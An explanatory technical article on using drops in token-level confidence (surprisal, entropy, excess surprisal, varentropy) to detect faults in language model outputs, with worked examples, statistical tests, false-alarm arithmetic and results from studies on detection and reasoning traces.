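# Drops in token-level confidence as anomaly signals in language models

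## What a confidence drop is and what can cause one

A language model continues text one token (a word, piece of a word, or punctuation mark) at a time. At each step, it uses the text so far to assign every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A separate piece of code, the sampler, picks one token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Often, a single token has nearly all the probability. A confidence drop occurs when the probability is instead spread over many tokens, or when the next token is one the model gave almost no probability.

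Drops are worth watching because they are very easy to record and some of them indicate a problem. The model may lack the fact it is about to state, or its output may no longer fit the preceding text. The machine may also have made an error in computing the output from the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Many drops are harmless, though. For example, confidence can fall at the start of a sentence because there are many good ways to begin it.

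### From context to token

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) works through an example with the prompt "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. The network turns the prompt into one raw score per word, called a logit: 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". Logits can be negative and need not sum to one, so the softmax function raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total. This gives the next-token distribution, 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08, which sums to one. A real model produces a probability for each of tens of thousands of tokens or more, and in principle none of them is exactly zero.

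The simplest sampler always picks the most likely token (greedy decoding), which produces generic and often repetitive text. Drawing tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities produces odd tokens often enough to spoil the text, because there are so many of them, even though each is improbable. Samplers therefore have settings for balancing the two.

Temperature, written T, divides every logit u before the softmax:

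p(v) = exp(u(v) / T) / Σ exp(u(w) / T)

with the sum running over every token w in the vocabulary. A temperature below 1 sharpens the distribution and a temperature above 1 flattens it. In the textbook's example T = 0.5 lifts "all" from 0.44 to 0.59 and T = 0.1 lifts it to 0.95, while T = 10 leaves the four words nearly level, between 0.23 and 0.27.

Top-k sampling keeps the k likeliest tokens, discards the rest and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one. *Hierarchical Neural Story Generation* (2018) used it with k = 10 to generate writing prompts. A fixed k doesn't suit every position because the number of plausible next tokens varies widely. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives two examples. After "2 + 2 =", the token "4" has 99% of the probability, so a k of 50 keeps 49 wrong answers. After "I enjoy eating", many foods are plausible, and a k of 5 discards most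 of them.

Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, adapts to this. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) proposed keeping the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, so the pool shrinks when the model's confidence is high and grows when it is low. They reported pools ranging from one token to about a thousand. Common values of p are 0.9 to 0.95, but production systems can be more permissive. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) gives 0.99 or 0.999 as typical for its Claude models.

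A confidence measurement depends on where in this chain it is taken, before or after temperature and before or after the cut. Measurements taken at one setting cannot always be converted to another afterwards. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) points out that logits stored from an answer at T = 0.1 do not yield the statistics of an answer at T = 1. At the higher temperature, the sampler would have picked a different token somewhere, which would have changed every later distribution.

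### Surprisal and entropy

The surprisal of a token x is minus the logarithm of its probability:

surprisal(x) = −ln p(x)

With the natural logarithm the unit is the nat. A certain token has a surprisal of 0, a token of probability 0.5 has 0.69 and a token of probability 0.01 has 4.61. (Some authors use the logarithm to base 2 and count in bits; one nat is about 1.44 bits.)

Entropy is the surprisal to expect, on average, before the sampler has drawn anything:

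H = −Σ p(v) ln p(v)

again over the whole vocabulary. Katz (2026), in *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains*, sets out both quantities in this form, and *Language models emulate certain cognitive profiles* (2024), which comes from research on reading, likewise defines entropy in context as the expected value of surprisal. Researchers on reading keep the two apart for a reason that carries over to machines. In *Testing the Predictions of Surprisal Theory in 11 Languages* (2023) surprisal stands for a reader's response to a word and entropy for anticipation before the word arrives. With a language model, likewise, entropy exists before the sampler acts and owes nothing to its choice at that position. Surprisal depends on the model and the sampler together.

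Two invented positions make the difference concrete. Take both at temperature 1, with no top-k or top-p cut.

| | Position A | Position B |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token distribution | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | one hundred tokens at 0.01 each |
| Entropy | 0.17 nats | 4.61 nats |
| Surprisal of a token with probability 0.01 | 4.61 nats | 4.61 nats |
| Chance that the sampler draws such a token | 3% | 100% |

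Position A is like "2 + 2 =" and position B is like "I enjoy eating". A token with probability 0.01 has the same surprisal at both positions, but it is unexpected only at A, because every token the model could draw at B has that probability. Excess surprisal, which is surprisal minus entropy, captures this difference. It is 4.44 nats at A and zero at B, and it can serve as the basis of a statistical test.

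Even at A, the rare token doesn't prove that anything is wrong, because a thousand tokens generated at positions like A should include about thirty such tokens.

Sampling settings can change both the entropy and which tokens can appear. Raising the temperature to 2 increases the entropy at A from 0.17 to 0.80 nats but has no effect at B, because equal logits stay equal when divided by the same number. With top-p set to 0.95, only the 0.97 token survives at A, so if a 0.01 token appears there, either the sampler has malfunctioned or the recorded probabilities are not the ones it used. With top-p set to 0.999, all four tokens survive, and a 0.01 token can appear by chance. Someone who has the probabilities but not the settings cannot distinguish a chance draw from a fault.

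### Two events under one name

A drop in confidence can be a flat distribution, where entropy is high whatever token follows, or an unlikely token from a peaked distribution, where entropy is low and only the surprisal is high. A flat distribution describes the model's prediction, while an unlikely token reflects the random draw or, if the model is scoring text a person wrote, how well the model and the text fit each other. *What Kind of Language Is Hard to Language-Model?* (2019) cautions that high surprisal in scored text may mean that a sentence is unusual or that the model failed to anticipate predictable words.

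Averaging surprisal over a stretch of text hides the differences between these events. Suppose ten positions are all like A, and the sampler draws the 0.97 token nine times and a 0.01 token once. The average surprisal is 0.49 nats. Replacing the 0.01 draw with a single position like B leaves the average unchanged. Ten tokens of probability 0.61 each also average about 0.49 nats, even though confidence doesn't drop at any of them.

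Taking the maximum instead of the mean picks out the local spike, which is why *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* computes both. But the maximum surprisal is 4.61 in both the stretch with the odd draw and the stretch with the flat position. Only the entropies distinguish them, with a maximum of 0.17 in the first stretch and 4.61 in the second.

It is less clear how much the choice between mean and maximum matters on real text. Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations*, tried to locate errors in sets of 300 flawed answers. On mathematics problems answered by a Llama model, at the stricter of two settings, maximum entropy located the error in 20% of cases and average entropy in 15%. On logic problems the figures were 18% and 19%. The margin of error is around five points, so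 neither measure was clearly better. Their own method succeeded in 45% of cases on mathematics and 42% on logic. It slightly changes the numerical representation of the earlier tokens and records how far each later token's probability falls. This measures how fragile a prediction is, which neither entropy nor surprisal does.

### Four explanations

The most common harmless cause is that several continuations are acceptable. In a logic puzzle, Wen and colleagues found a closing sentence that began with "At" (probability 0.252), where "After" (0.222) and "Now" (0.173) led to the same conclusion in slightly different words. Some of the spread in probability at such positions comes from alternative spellings or phrasings, and some comes from real ambiguity in the input. Katz asked models to place statements on rating scales and found that entropy over the ratings tended to be higher for ambiguous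 statements than for clear ones, though a single researcher had assigned the labels.

A drop can also come from missing knowledge. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Gumaan, 2025) gives the example of a model that names different proteins on different runs when asked which protein the drug Sotorasib targets. Here too the probability is spread across candidates, but only one of them is right.

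Both are genuine uncertainty, in that the distribution is behaving as it should. Statisticians call the first kind aleatoric, because it lies in the subject itself, and the second epistemic, because it lies in what the model has failed to learn. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) states that per-token entropy cannot by itself separate the two. For example, position B's entropy would still be 4.61 if it held a hundred proteins instead of a hundred foods. The paper also states that token probabilities mix variation in wording with uncertainty about meaning.

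In a model fault, the machine computes the weights' output correctly, but the resulting distribution no longer fits the context. Holtzman and colleagues gave GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, a news item about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes and sampled its continuation from the full distribution. The text described cattle called "Bolivian Cavalleros" and then became gibberish. They attributed this to the sampler drawing too many unlikely tokens, which created a context from which the model could not return to normal text.

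Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, used much the same idea in a toy model that counts the tokens in its training data and switches to a high-entropy "derailed" distribution as soon as the context contains a token that occurred there only once. The model is crude, but it predicts that derailment should become less frequent only very slowly as training data grows, because human language always contains more rare tokens. They found roughly this pattern in real models for prose, where larger models were about as prone to rising entropy as smaller ones. Larger models did improve on computer code, where rare items are scarcer.

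Finally, computation faults in the hardware, numerical code or sampler can make the output differ from what the weights and settings should produce. In August 2025, for example, a Thai greeting appeared in the middle of answers to English questions after Anthropic misconfigured some of its servers. A correct computation would have given such a token a tiny probability, and so a very large surprisal.

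A fault can also leave confidence high. In the footballers' puzzle, the model wrote "left" where the correct word was "right", and it gave "left" a probability of 0.773, which is a surprisal of 0.26 nats. The harmless "At" had a surprisal of 1.38 nats, so any surprisal threshold low enough to flag the error would also have flagged the harmless word. Holtzman and colleagues found that each time a phrase recurs, the model makes a further recurrence more probable, so a model stuck in a loop appears more confident with each repetition. The faulty servers also assigned a high probability to the Thai greeting, so logs of those same probabilities would presumably have shown nothing odd at that token.

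### What to compare a drop with

A value is low only relative to some baseline. The most readily available baseline is the model's own entropy at the same position, which is the comparison that separates A from B. It requires no second run and no past data. This comparison works well for detecting a sampler whose choices don't match the distribution it received, but it doesn't help when the distribution itself is wrong, because the surprisal and the entropy are then both computed from the same faulty numbers.

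Another standard is the model's record on similar inputs, which can show whether the model is well calibrated. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. One dry day after such a forecast is no evidence against the forecaster, and one wet day after a 10% forecast is very little evidence. Similarly, if a model gives probability 0.97 to the most likely token at a thousand positions like A, other tokens should turn up about thirty times, give or take five. A hundred would show that something was wrong, but a single one shows nothing about calibration, because the 3% describes how often other tokens appear across all thousand positions.

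Checking the model with this count also requires text that the model didn't generate. In the model's own text, a working sampler will draw the rare tokens 3% of the time by construction, however wrong the model may be about the world, so the count checks only the sampler.

A language model has entropy calibration if the entropy of its own output equals its average surprisal on human text. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) found that the models of its day were miscalibrated. Their entropy per word rose as the output grew longer, whereas a perfectly calibrated generator's would have stayed steady. Cao and colleagues repeated the measurement on newer open models with up to about 70 billion parameters, averaging over 5,000 samples in each setting. The entropy of the models' own text rose from one position to the next, while surprisal on human text stayed flat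 or fell slightly. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) points out that even a model with a small error per step can drift without limit over a long enough text.

Those were mostly base models, which have learned only to continue text. Further training to follow instructions lowers entropy, and Cao and colleagues found that it had fallen too low in the largest models. An entropy of 2 nats, for example, might therefore be routine late in a base model's story but unusual early in an assistant's reply. "Similar inputs" must mean the same model, the same kind of text and roughly the same distance into the output, so this standard takes more work to apply than it seems.

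A score can separate good answers from bad ones without being calibrated. If a model gives 0.9 to every right answer and 0.8 to every wrong one, the scores rank the answers perfectly, but 0.8 does not mean a four-in-five chance of being right. Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, criticize earlier work for focusing mainly on ranking. They found that fitting a single temperature to data improved both ranking and calibration on question-answering tasks and beat more elaborate corrections. Entropy also needs correcting before it can be read as a probability of error. Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, correct their entropy-based scores with Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from raw scores to observed outcomes. Both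 corrections are fitted to many past answers and can mislead if the next input is of another kind.

The strictest standard is a reference computation, which is a second, trusted run of the same model on the same tokens. Anthropic had something like this for one small piece of its sampling code, which returned correct results on ordinary processors and wrong ones on the company's specialised chips. Apart from small rounding differences between machines, the two runs should agree at every position, so a large gap points to a computation fault, even where the faulty run's confidence was high. This check requires extra computing and access to the weights. It cannot detect missing knowledge or derailment, because both recur in the second run. For example, a model that lacks information about which protein Sotorasib targets will have equally low confidence in both runs.

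## Testing whether a drop is larger than the input explains

At position A, where one token has probability 0.97 and three others have 0.01 each, a rare token has an excess surprisal of 4.44 nats. Whether that is large depends on how much the excess normally varies at such a position. The next-token distribution also determines this variation, so the comparison between surprisal and entropy can be turned into a statistical test.

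### Excess surprisal and varentropy

The excess of a token x, −ln p(x) − H, is positive when the token was less likely than the tokens the position usually produces and negative when it was more likely. The normal size of these deviations comes from the varentropy, which is the variance of surprisal under the same distribution:

V = Σ p(v) (−ln p(v) − H)²

The square root of the varentropy V is the standard deviation of the surprisal, in nats. At position A, the common token has a surprisal of 0.03 and the rare ones have 4.61, so V is 0.61 and the standard deviation is 0.78. At position B, all hundred tokens have probability 0.01 and therefore the same surprisal, so V is zero even though the entropy is high.

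If the sampler really draws from p, the excess is zero on average, because entropy is by definition the average surprisal under p. At position A, 97% of draws have an excess of −0.137 and 3% have an excess of 4.44, and the two contributions cancel. They cancel at every position in the same way, whatever text came before, so the excess has no tendency to build up over a long text. Nor do earlier excesses help to predict the average of later ones, which means that their variances simply add. This gives a test statistic for a whole text:

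z = Σ excess / √(Σ V)

With a working sampler, z should stay within a few units of zero.

Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2024) proved in *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* that as a text grows, its average surprisal converges to the average entropy of the distributions that produced it. They assumed only that every possible token has a probability above some tiny floor, such as one in ten billion, so the result holds even if the text's statistics change and its tokens depend on one another. The texts whose average surprisal is within a small margin of this average entropy are called the typical set. Nearly every long text a model writes falls inside its typical set, although the set contains only a vanishing fraction of all grammatical texts.

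### One token against many

Dividing 4.44 by 0.78 gives the rare token at position A a score of about 5.7. A score that far from zero occurs in 3% of draws at position A, but would occur only about once in a hundred million draws from a normal distribution.

The bell curve fails here because the excess at one position is lopsided, with many small negative values and a few large positive ones. Chebyshev's inequality is safer because it holds for any distribution. It says that the chance of landing more than α standard deviations from the average is at most 1/α². For a score of 5.7 that limit is 3.1%, and the actual chance at position A is almost that high. Mudireddy and colleagues also apply the inequality to whole texts, using an informal argument that treats the tokens as independent draws, and leave a bell-curve approximation to future work.

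Many positions together can reveal a fault that no single token can. Suppose a bug makes the sampler lose the top token at 1% of positions like A, so it has to pick one of the three rare tokens there. The rate of rare tokens then rises from 3% to 3.97%.

| | 1,000 positions | 10,000 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Rare tokens expected from a working sampler | 30 | 300 |
| Extra rare tokens caused by the bug | about 10 | about 97 |
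| Standard deviation of the count | 5.4 | 17.1 |
| Average score | 1.8 | 5.7 |

A score of 1.8 is unremarkable, but the 5.7 in the last column is strong evidence because it comes from a count of several hundred tokens, and counts that large follow a bell curve closely. The average score grows with the square root of the number of positions and reaches 3 after about 2,800. In real text it would take more positions, since only some resemble A.

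Positions like B contribute nothing. If the sampler always picked the same one of the hundred tokens there, the text would be badly wrong, but every excess would still be zero. The test uses only the probabilities of the chosen tokens, so it cannot detect a preference among equally probable ones.

### The entropy has to match the sampler

The excess averages zero only if the recorded probabilities are the ones the sampler used. A mismatch can shift the average even when nothing has malfunctioned. Suppose the log holds the distribution at temperature 1 while the sampler runs at temperature 0.5. At positions like A, rare tokens then appear about three times in 10,000 draws instead of 300, and after 1,000 positions z averages −5.5. If the sampler runs at temperature 2, rare tokens make up 23% of draws and z averages about +38.

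Greedy decoding is the extreme example. It always picks the most likely token, which has the lowest surprisal at its position. The lowest surprisal can't exceed the average, so the excess is never positive and z drifts steadily downwards. A single positive excess therefore proves that the sampler didn't take the top token of the recorded distribution. Checking directly whether each token ranks first is better, because a second-ranked token can also have a negative excess.

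Another mismatch arises when the log holds only the top few tokens, as it often does when the model belongs to someone else and the provider returns a short list of log-probabilities. It is tempting to rescale the listed probabilities so that they sum to one and to compute the entropy from those. This always gives too low a figure unless the missing tokens had no probability at all. Rescaling moves the tail's probability onto the likeliest tokens, which makes the distribution more concentrated than it was. At position B, a list of 20 tokens gives an entropy of 3.00 nats instead of 4.61. Every token then seems to have an excess of 1.61 nats, when the true excess is zero. (If the sampler itself used top-k with k = 20, the rescaled figures are correct, provided that the surprisal comes from them too.)

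*Glimpse* (2024) addresses this problem by estimating the missing part of a proprietary model's distribution. In its example, the context is the word "President", and the most likely next tokens are "Joe" (0.37), "Biden" (0.24) and "Donald" (0.11). If a provider returned only those three, the rescaled entropy would be 1.00 nat. But the unlisted tokens share the remaining 0.28 of the probability, with at most 0.11 each, so the true entropy is at least 1.61 nats. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, it could be as high as 4.34 nats if the remaining probability were spread evenly. Estimating the tail amounts to picking a value in this range, and any error in that value carries over directly into the excess.

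### Why a corrupted distribution can pass

Even with perfect records, z compares two numbers that come from the same distribution. Suppose a numerical error swaps two entries at position A, so that a Thai word gets the 0.97 probability that belonged to the correct English word. The sampler will almost certainly draw the Thai word, and its excess will be −0.137, the same as the English word's would have been. The error could recur at every position without moving z away from zero. The theorem of Mudireddy and colleagues also covers this case, because its proof does not require the distributions to be sensible.

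For the same reason, z does not detect gradual drift, such as the rising entropy reported in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*. If entropy rises from 2 to 4 nats, a working sampler's average surprisal also rises from 2 to 4 nats, so the excess of surprisal over entropy still averages zero.

Good performance on ordinary text does not rule out such drift either. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* derives a limit on the gap between a model's surprisal on real text and the entropy of its own output. For T tokens, a vocabulary of M tokens and an error of ε per token, the limit is

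√(2ε(T + 1)) × (T ln M + ln(1/ε))

With ε = 0.01, T = 1,000 and M = 50,000, this comes to about 48,000 nats. No text of that length can have an entropy above 10,820 nats, so the formula rules out nothing. It gives a worst case, and real models drift far less, so the size of the drift has to be measured.

Detecting a bad distribution requires something outside it for comparison, such as the human text that Cao and colleagues used or a second run of the same model (covered in a later section). The option that takes the fewest resources is a record of what good outputs looked like in the past.

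### Comparing with past data: the typicality test

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, built a test of this kind for image models. They wanted to explain an earlier finding that a model trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, gave higher probability to photographs of house numbers than to its own training images, yet never generated house numbers. An alarm that goes off only when surprisal is high would miss such images.

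Their explanation was that the most probable items can lie outside the typical set. For example, if a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the single most probable sequence of a thousand flips is all heads, but nobody will ever see it. A typical sequence has about 600 heads, and its average surprisal is close to the entropy. The test therefore flags a batch of images if its average surprisal is too far above or below the model's entropy.

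The tester first estimates the model's entropy as its average surprisal on the training images, which worked better in practice than an estimate from images the model generated. The tester then repeatedly draws random batches from held-out images of the same kind and records how far each batch's average surprisal is from that entropy. The 99th percentile of those distances becomes the threshold for new batches.

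The results depended heavily on which image collections were used for training and testing. A model trained on house numbers flagged 98% of pairs of CIFAR-10 images, with false alarms on about 1% of normal pairs. In the reverse case, a model trained on CIFAR-10 flagged only 42% of pairs of house numbers, although it flagged every batch of ten. Another model, trained on pictures of clothing, flagged only 1% of batches of 25 pictures of letters, which was no more than chance. The surprisals of the clothes and the letters overlapped almost perfectly, so no threshold on surprisal could have separated them. A different test, which used the images themselves as well as the model, flagged every batch of ten.

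Nalisnick and colleagues also noted that, because of its design, the test misses unusual inputs if they all fall inside the model's typical set, however large the batch. This is more likely with high-entropy models, because their typical sets are larger.

When applied to text, this test differs from z mainly in using a fixed entropy value from past data. A model stuck in a loop repeats itself with growing confidence, so its surprisal and entropy fall together and z stays near zero. Comparing the loop's surprisal with the average for past texts would flag it as far too predictable, but would also flag unusually easy or difficult prompts. Because a language model's entropy changes with every context, while an image model's is a single number, the baseline has to come from similar prompts.

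### Scoring text of unknown origin

The same statistic has also been used to detect machine-written text. *Fast-DetectGPT* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) scored a passage by taking its log-probability, subtracting the average log-probability of alternative tokens at the same positions, and dividing by the standard deviation. When one model supplies both the probabilities and the alternatives, this score is z with the sign reversed. An earlier method, DetectGPT, rewrote each passage about a hundred times and scored every version. Fast-DetectGPT needed only one pass through the model and ran 340 times faster.

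They measured success by AUC, which is the chance that a detector scores a random machine-written passage above a random human one. A value of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On news, encyclopedia passages and stories, with five open models that each scored their own output, they found:

| Score | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Entropy alone | 0.50 |
| Log-probability alone | 0.87 |
| DetectGPT | 0.96 |
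| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.99 |

Entropy alone was useless, but subtracting it from surprisal removed most of the errors that came from using log-probability. This is good evidence for correcting surprisal for the difficulty of each position. Dividing by the standard deviation helped less.

Human passages scored around 0 and machine passages around 3. A model that samples from its own distribution at temperature 1, with no top-k or top-p cut, should average 0, so by this measure the human text looked more like a fair draw from the model than the model's own output did. Bao and colleagues attribute the difference to machines, which learn from the writing of many people at once, tending to choose likelier words. That cannot fully explain the result when a model scores its own text, because plain draws average zero whatever the model has learned. A score of 3 implies that the passages were not plain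 draws from the distribution used for scoring. A lower temperature or a top-k or top-p cut would raise the score. In separate trials with k = 40, p = 0.96 and a temperature of 0.8, the method still outperformed DetectGPT.

Bao and colleagues used smaller open models to score text from ChatGPT and GPT-4, whose full probabilities were not available. The AUC was 0.96 for ChatGPT and 0.91 for GPT-4. On stories, with the threshold set to misclassify 1% of human texts, the method detected 87% of ChatGPT's. Scoring with a substitute model can reduce accuracy, however. For news passages by a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the AUC was 0.93 when that model did the scoring and 0.70 when the substitutes did. Bao and colleagues also warn that detectors of this kind may wrongly flag more text by non-native English speakers. These results are for 2023 generators and don't establish how well the score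 works on text from 2026 models.

A related idea uses only the tokens where the model was confident and wrong. Zhang and Wu (2024), in *Adaptive Pre-training Data Detection for Large Language Models via Surprising Tokens*, tested whether a text was in a model's training data. They selected "surprising tokens", whose probability is among the lowest in the text and whose position has entropy below a threshold. A rare token would qualify at position A but not at position B. The text's score is the average log-probability of the selected tokens, on the theory that a model assigns slightly higher probability to even the unexpected tokens of a text it was trained on.

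On 32-word Wikipedia passages from one benchmark, the method reached an AUC of 0.86 with LLaMA-7B, while the best of six other methods reached 0.67. Its advantage nearly disappeared on other text. On web pages from a large public training set, its AUC was between 0.55 and 0.57, about the same as plain average surprisal. On books, its AUC ranged from 0.60 to 0.65. For the opening pages of books, a higher AUC of 0.74 came from a method that uses how well a file-compression program can shrink the text as a comparison.

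There are two reasons to be cautious about the best result. Zhang and Wu searched a grid of thresholds and reported the best combination for each experiment, which favours any method with settings to tune. The Wikipedia benchmark also separates training texts from new ones by date, so a detector could succeed by recognising recent topics. When Zhang and Wu examined such splits, the AUC rose from 0.69 to 0.76 for Wikipedia but fell from 0.79 to 0.73 for scientific papers.

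Their experiments support using both conditions together. For one model and set of books, low entropy alone gave an AUC of about 0.52 and low probability alone about 0.56. The best combination, with an entropy limit of 2.5 nats and tokens from the least likely 40%, gave 0.65. This is encouraging but indirect evidence for anomaly detection, because the experiments tested for familiarity with a text rather than for a fault.

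### Thresholds and false alarms

A monitor needs a threshold for raising an alarm. Hyndman and Frazier (2026), in *Anomaly detection using surprisals*, define this threshold as a probability instead of in nats or standard deviations. Each observation's score is the probability of a surprisal at least as large as its own. If the probabilities are correct, flagging every observation with a score of at most α gives a false-alarm rate of at most α.

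The score is valid even where surprisal doesn't follow a bell curve. At position A, the rare tokens have a score of 0.03, because 3% of draws are at least that surprising. With α at 1%, no token at A would raise an alarm, even though the rare tokens' surprisal is 5.7 standard deviations above the mean. At position B, every token has a score of 1.

The tail probabilities for A and B come from the model's own distribution, so if that distribution is corrupted, they will be wrong too. The alternative is to count how often surprisals as large as the observed one occurred in past data. Hyndman and Frazier show that such counts can work even if the model that produced the surprisals is substantially wrong, as long as it ranks the most unusual cases in roughly the right order. They tested this on death rates, cricket scores and geyser eruptions, not on language models.

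Pooling past data from different contexts makes the score measure how unusual a value is among all observations, rather than among those from similar contexts. In a log where half the positions are like A and half like B, a surprisal of 4.61 occurs in 51.5% of entries, so a rare token at A looks ordinary. Pooling the excess instead helps a great deal, since an excess of 4.44 occurs in only 1.5% of entries. That still differs from the 3% rate at A itself, and dividing by the standard deviation would not remove the difference, because the distributions vary in shape as well as width.

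A token can have an unremarkable surprisal overall and still be very strange for its position. Batting records in cricket offer an analogy. Trent Boult, a New Zealand bowler, finished 46 of his 94 innings without being dismissed, and sixteen players with at least 20 innings had a higher proportion. But given how few runs he scored and when he began his career, a statistical model predicted only 22, and he ranked as the second most anomalous of 3,214 batters.

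Narrow baselines need a lot of data. Hyndman and Frazier suggest at least ten past observations beyond the threshold, which keeps the error in the estimated tail probability to about 30%. For a threshold of 1%, that means 1,000 observations from similar contexts. With fewer observations, they recommend fitting a standard curve for extreme values to the largest tenth or so of the surprisals. The past data should also come from outputs known to be sound. If a monitor ranks the tokens of a text only against each other, it will flag the top 1% whether or not anything is wrong.

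Neighbouring tokens may also make a poor baseline because they tend to resemble each other. Nakul, Muthukumar and Pananjady (2026), in *Next-token functional estimation*, studied estimates of how likely the next item in a sequence is to be new. The usual method leaves out one item at a time and checks whether the rest contain it. When neighbouring items resemble each other, this makes the missing item look too predictable. In one simulation, the error stayed the same however long the sequence grew. Leaving out a stretch of items after each point corrected it. The simulations used simple random processes, but text has the same kind of dependence between neighbours, so a baseline made from the surrounding sentence may well have the same error.

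Even a correct threshold produces many false alarms, because a text has so many tokens. A false-alarm rate of 1% per token means an average of ten false alarms in a sound text of 1,000 tokens, and almost every text of that length would have at least one. If one token in 10,000 is faulty and the monitor catches every one, it will still raise about a hundred false alarms for each real one. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a 1,000-token text at 1%, the rate per token has to be about one in 100,000. Setting that threshold from past data takes a million tokens, by the guideline of ten observations beyond the threshold.

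Looking for alarms that occur together is usually better. Hyndman and Frazier examined 29,240 values from French death rates between 1816 and 1999 at a 1% threshold, which should give about 292 false alarms. They kept an alarm only if at least three age groups of the same sex were anomalous in the same year. The remaining years matched cholera outbreaks, wars, the suppression of the Paris Commune and the influenza of 1918. A monitor for text could similarly require several alarms close together, or average confidence over a window, as methods for long reasoning do. This works for faults that persist, but not for a fault that spoils a single token, because it doesn't produce a cluster of alarms.

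High surprisals also cluster when nothing is wrong. In the French data, a year with a surprisal in the top tenth had a 25% chance of being followed by another such year, compared with 10% if years were independent. If confidence in a sound text also falls in stretches, there will be more false clusters than a calculation that assumes independent tokens predicts. Estimating how many more requires past texts.

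### Does the least confident position mark the error?

If a text is known to contain an error, a monitor could inspect the least confident token instead of using a threshold. In *Corrective Diffusion Language Models*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested how often this would find the error. They replaced one token in each correct program with another of the same type, such as "<" with "<=" or one variable name with another, and kept the altered program only if it failed its tests. Every example therefore contained a real fault in a known place.

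The models in this experiment were masked diffusion models, which fill in hidden positions anywhere in the text over several rounds, using the words on both sides, instead of writing from left to right. Confidence here means the probability that the model, after reading the entire program once, gives to the token already in place.

| Model | Average confidence in correct tokens minus confidence in the error | Error was the least confident token | Error was among the five least confident |
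|---|---|---|---|
| Dream-7B | 0.578 | 9.4% | 59.0% |
| LLaDA-8B | 0.235 | 17.8% | 77.0% |
| Open-dCoder-0.5B | 0.106 | 14.7% | 50.9% |

Dream-7B had by far the largest gap in average confidence, but it least often gave the error the lowest confidence in the program. The two measures differ because the error has to rank below every correct token, not just below the average one. Suppose a program has 99 correct tokens, and each has a 3% chance of a lower confidence than the error. That corresponds to a high AUC of 0.97. If the chances are independent, the error still ranks last in only about 5% of such programs, since 0.97^99 ≈ 0.049.

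The ranking also used probability without correcting for entropy. A correct variable name may have low confidence because several other names would have worked as well, and it will then rank below a real error at a position where the model gave most of the probability to one symbol.

Poor ranking made repair harder. Zhang and colleagues had the models hide every token with a confidence of 0.9 or less and fill it in again. Of the programs with a single error, Dream-7B had repaired 77.6% after one round but only 73.2% after four, because it kept replacing correct tokens. The other two models improved with more rounds, but Open-dCoder-0.5B reached only 25.1%.

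One study traces the problem to training. A masked diffusion model learns only from hidden positions, so nothing teaches it to give a low probability to a wrong visible token. Adding training on deliberately corrupted visible tokens widened the confidence gap in 14 of 15 comparisons with a model that had the same amount of ordinary training. Errors also appeared more often among the least confident tokens.

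Models that generate text from left to right differ in this respect, because training covers their prediction for every token of a text. However, they predict each token without seeing what follows, so a wrong variable name may look plausible until a later line uses the right one. The figures for Dream-7B therefore can't be applied to them. The closest evidence for left-to-right models is the Llama experiment by Wen and colleagues, where the position of highest entropy also missed most of the errors.

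## Drops during long reasoning

Reasoning models write out their working, called a reasoning trace, before answering. On a hard competition problem the trace can run to tens of thousands of tokens, so a per-token alarm with a false-alarm rate of 1% would go off hundreds of times. Researchers therefore mostly look for stretches of low confidence in a trace, or for its lowest point, and test whether these predict a wrong final answer. Answers to competition problems are easy to check, so there is plenty of such evidence. But a wrong answer can have many causes, and a successful prediction doesn't identify which one produced the drop.

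In long reasoning, a confidence drop usually means that the next-token distribution has flattened. The main measures of confidence at a position ignore which token the sampler picked there, so drawing an unlikely token from a peaked distribution doesn't count as a drop.

### Weak stretches

A standard way to get better answers from a reasoning model is to run it many times on the same problem and take the most common answer (majority voting). Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, tried to improve the vote by removing the traces in which confidence had been low. They score each position by its token confidence:

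C = −(1/k) Σ ln p(v)

with the sum running over the k likeliest tokens. A high C means a peaked distribution. This looks the wrong way round, because each term is a surprisal, but a peaked distribution leaves almost nothing for the runners-up, and their surprisals are then very large. If one token is nearly certain and the next nineteen have a probability of one in 100 million each, C is 17.5 for k = 20. At position B, where a hundred tokens have 0.01 each, C is 4.61.

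The most likely token hardly affects the score, since it is only one of k terms and its surprisal is small. The score can therefore mislead when k is small. With k = 4, position A scores 3.46, lower than position B, even though one token at A has probability 0.97. A's other three tokens have the same surprisal as the tokens at B. With k = 20, and sixteen more tokens that each have a probability of one in 100 million, A would score 15.4. Fu and colleagues used k = 20 in their published code, which is large enough to avoid the problem in this example.

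Group confidence is the average of C over a sliding window of recent tokens, usually 1,024 or 2,048. Suppose every position in a 2,048-token window scores 17, the default stopping threshold in the code. If position B replaces one of them, the average falls by 12.4 / 2,048, or 0.006, to 16.994. It would take about 165 such positions, or 8% of the window, to lower the average by one nat. Group confidence cannot detect an isolated fault, such as one garbled word in an otherwise sound reasoning trace.

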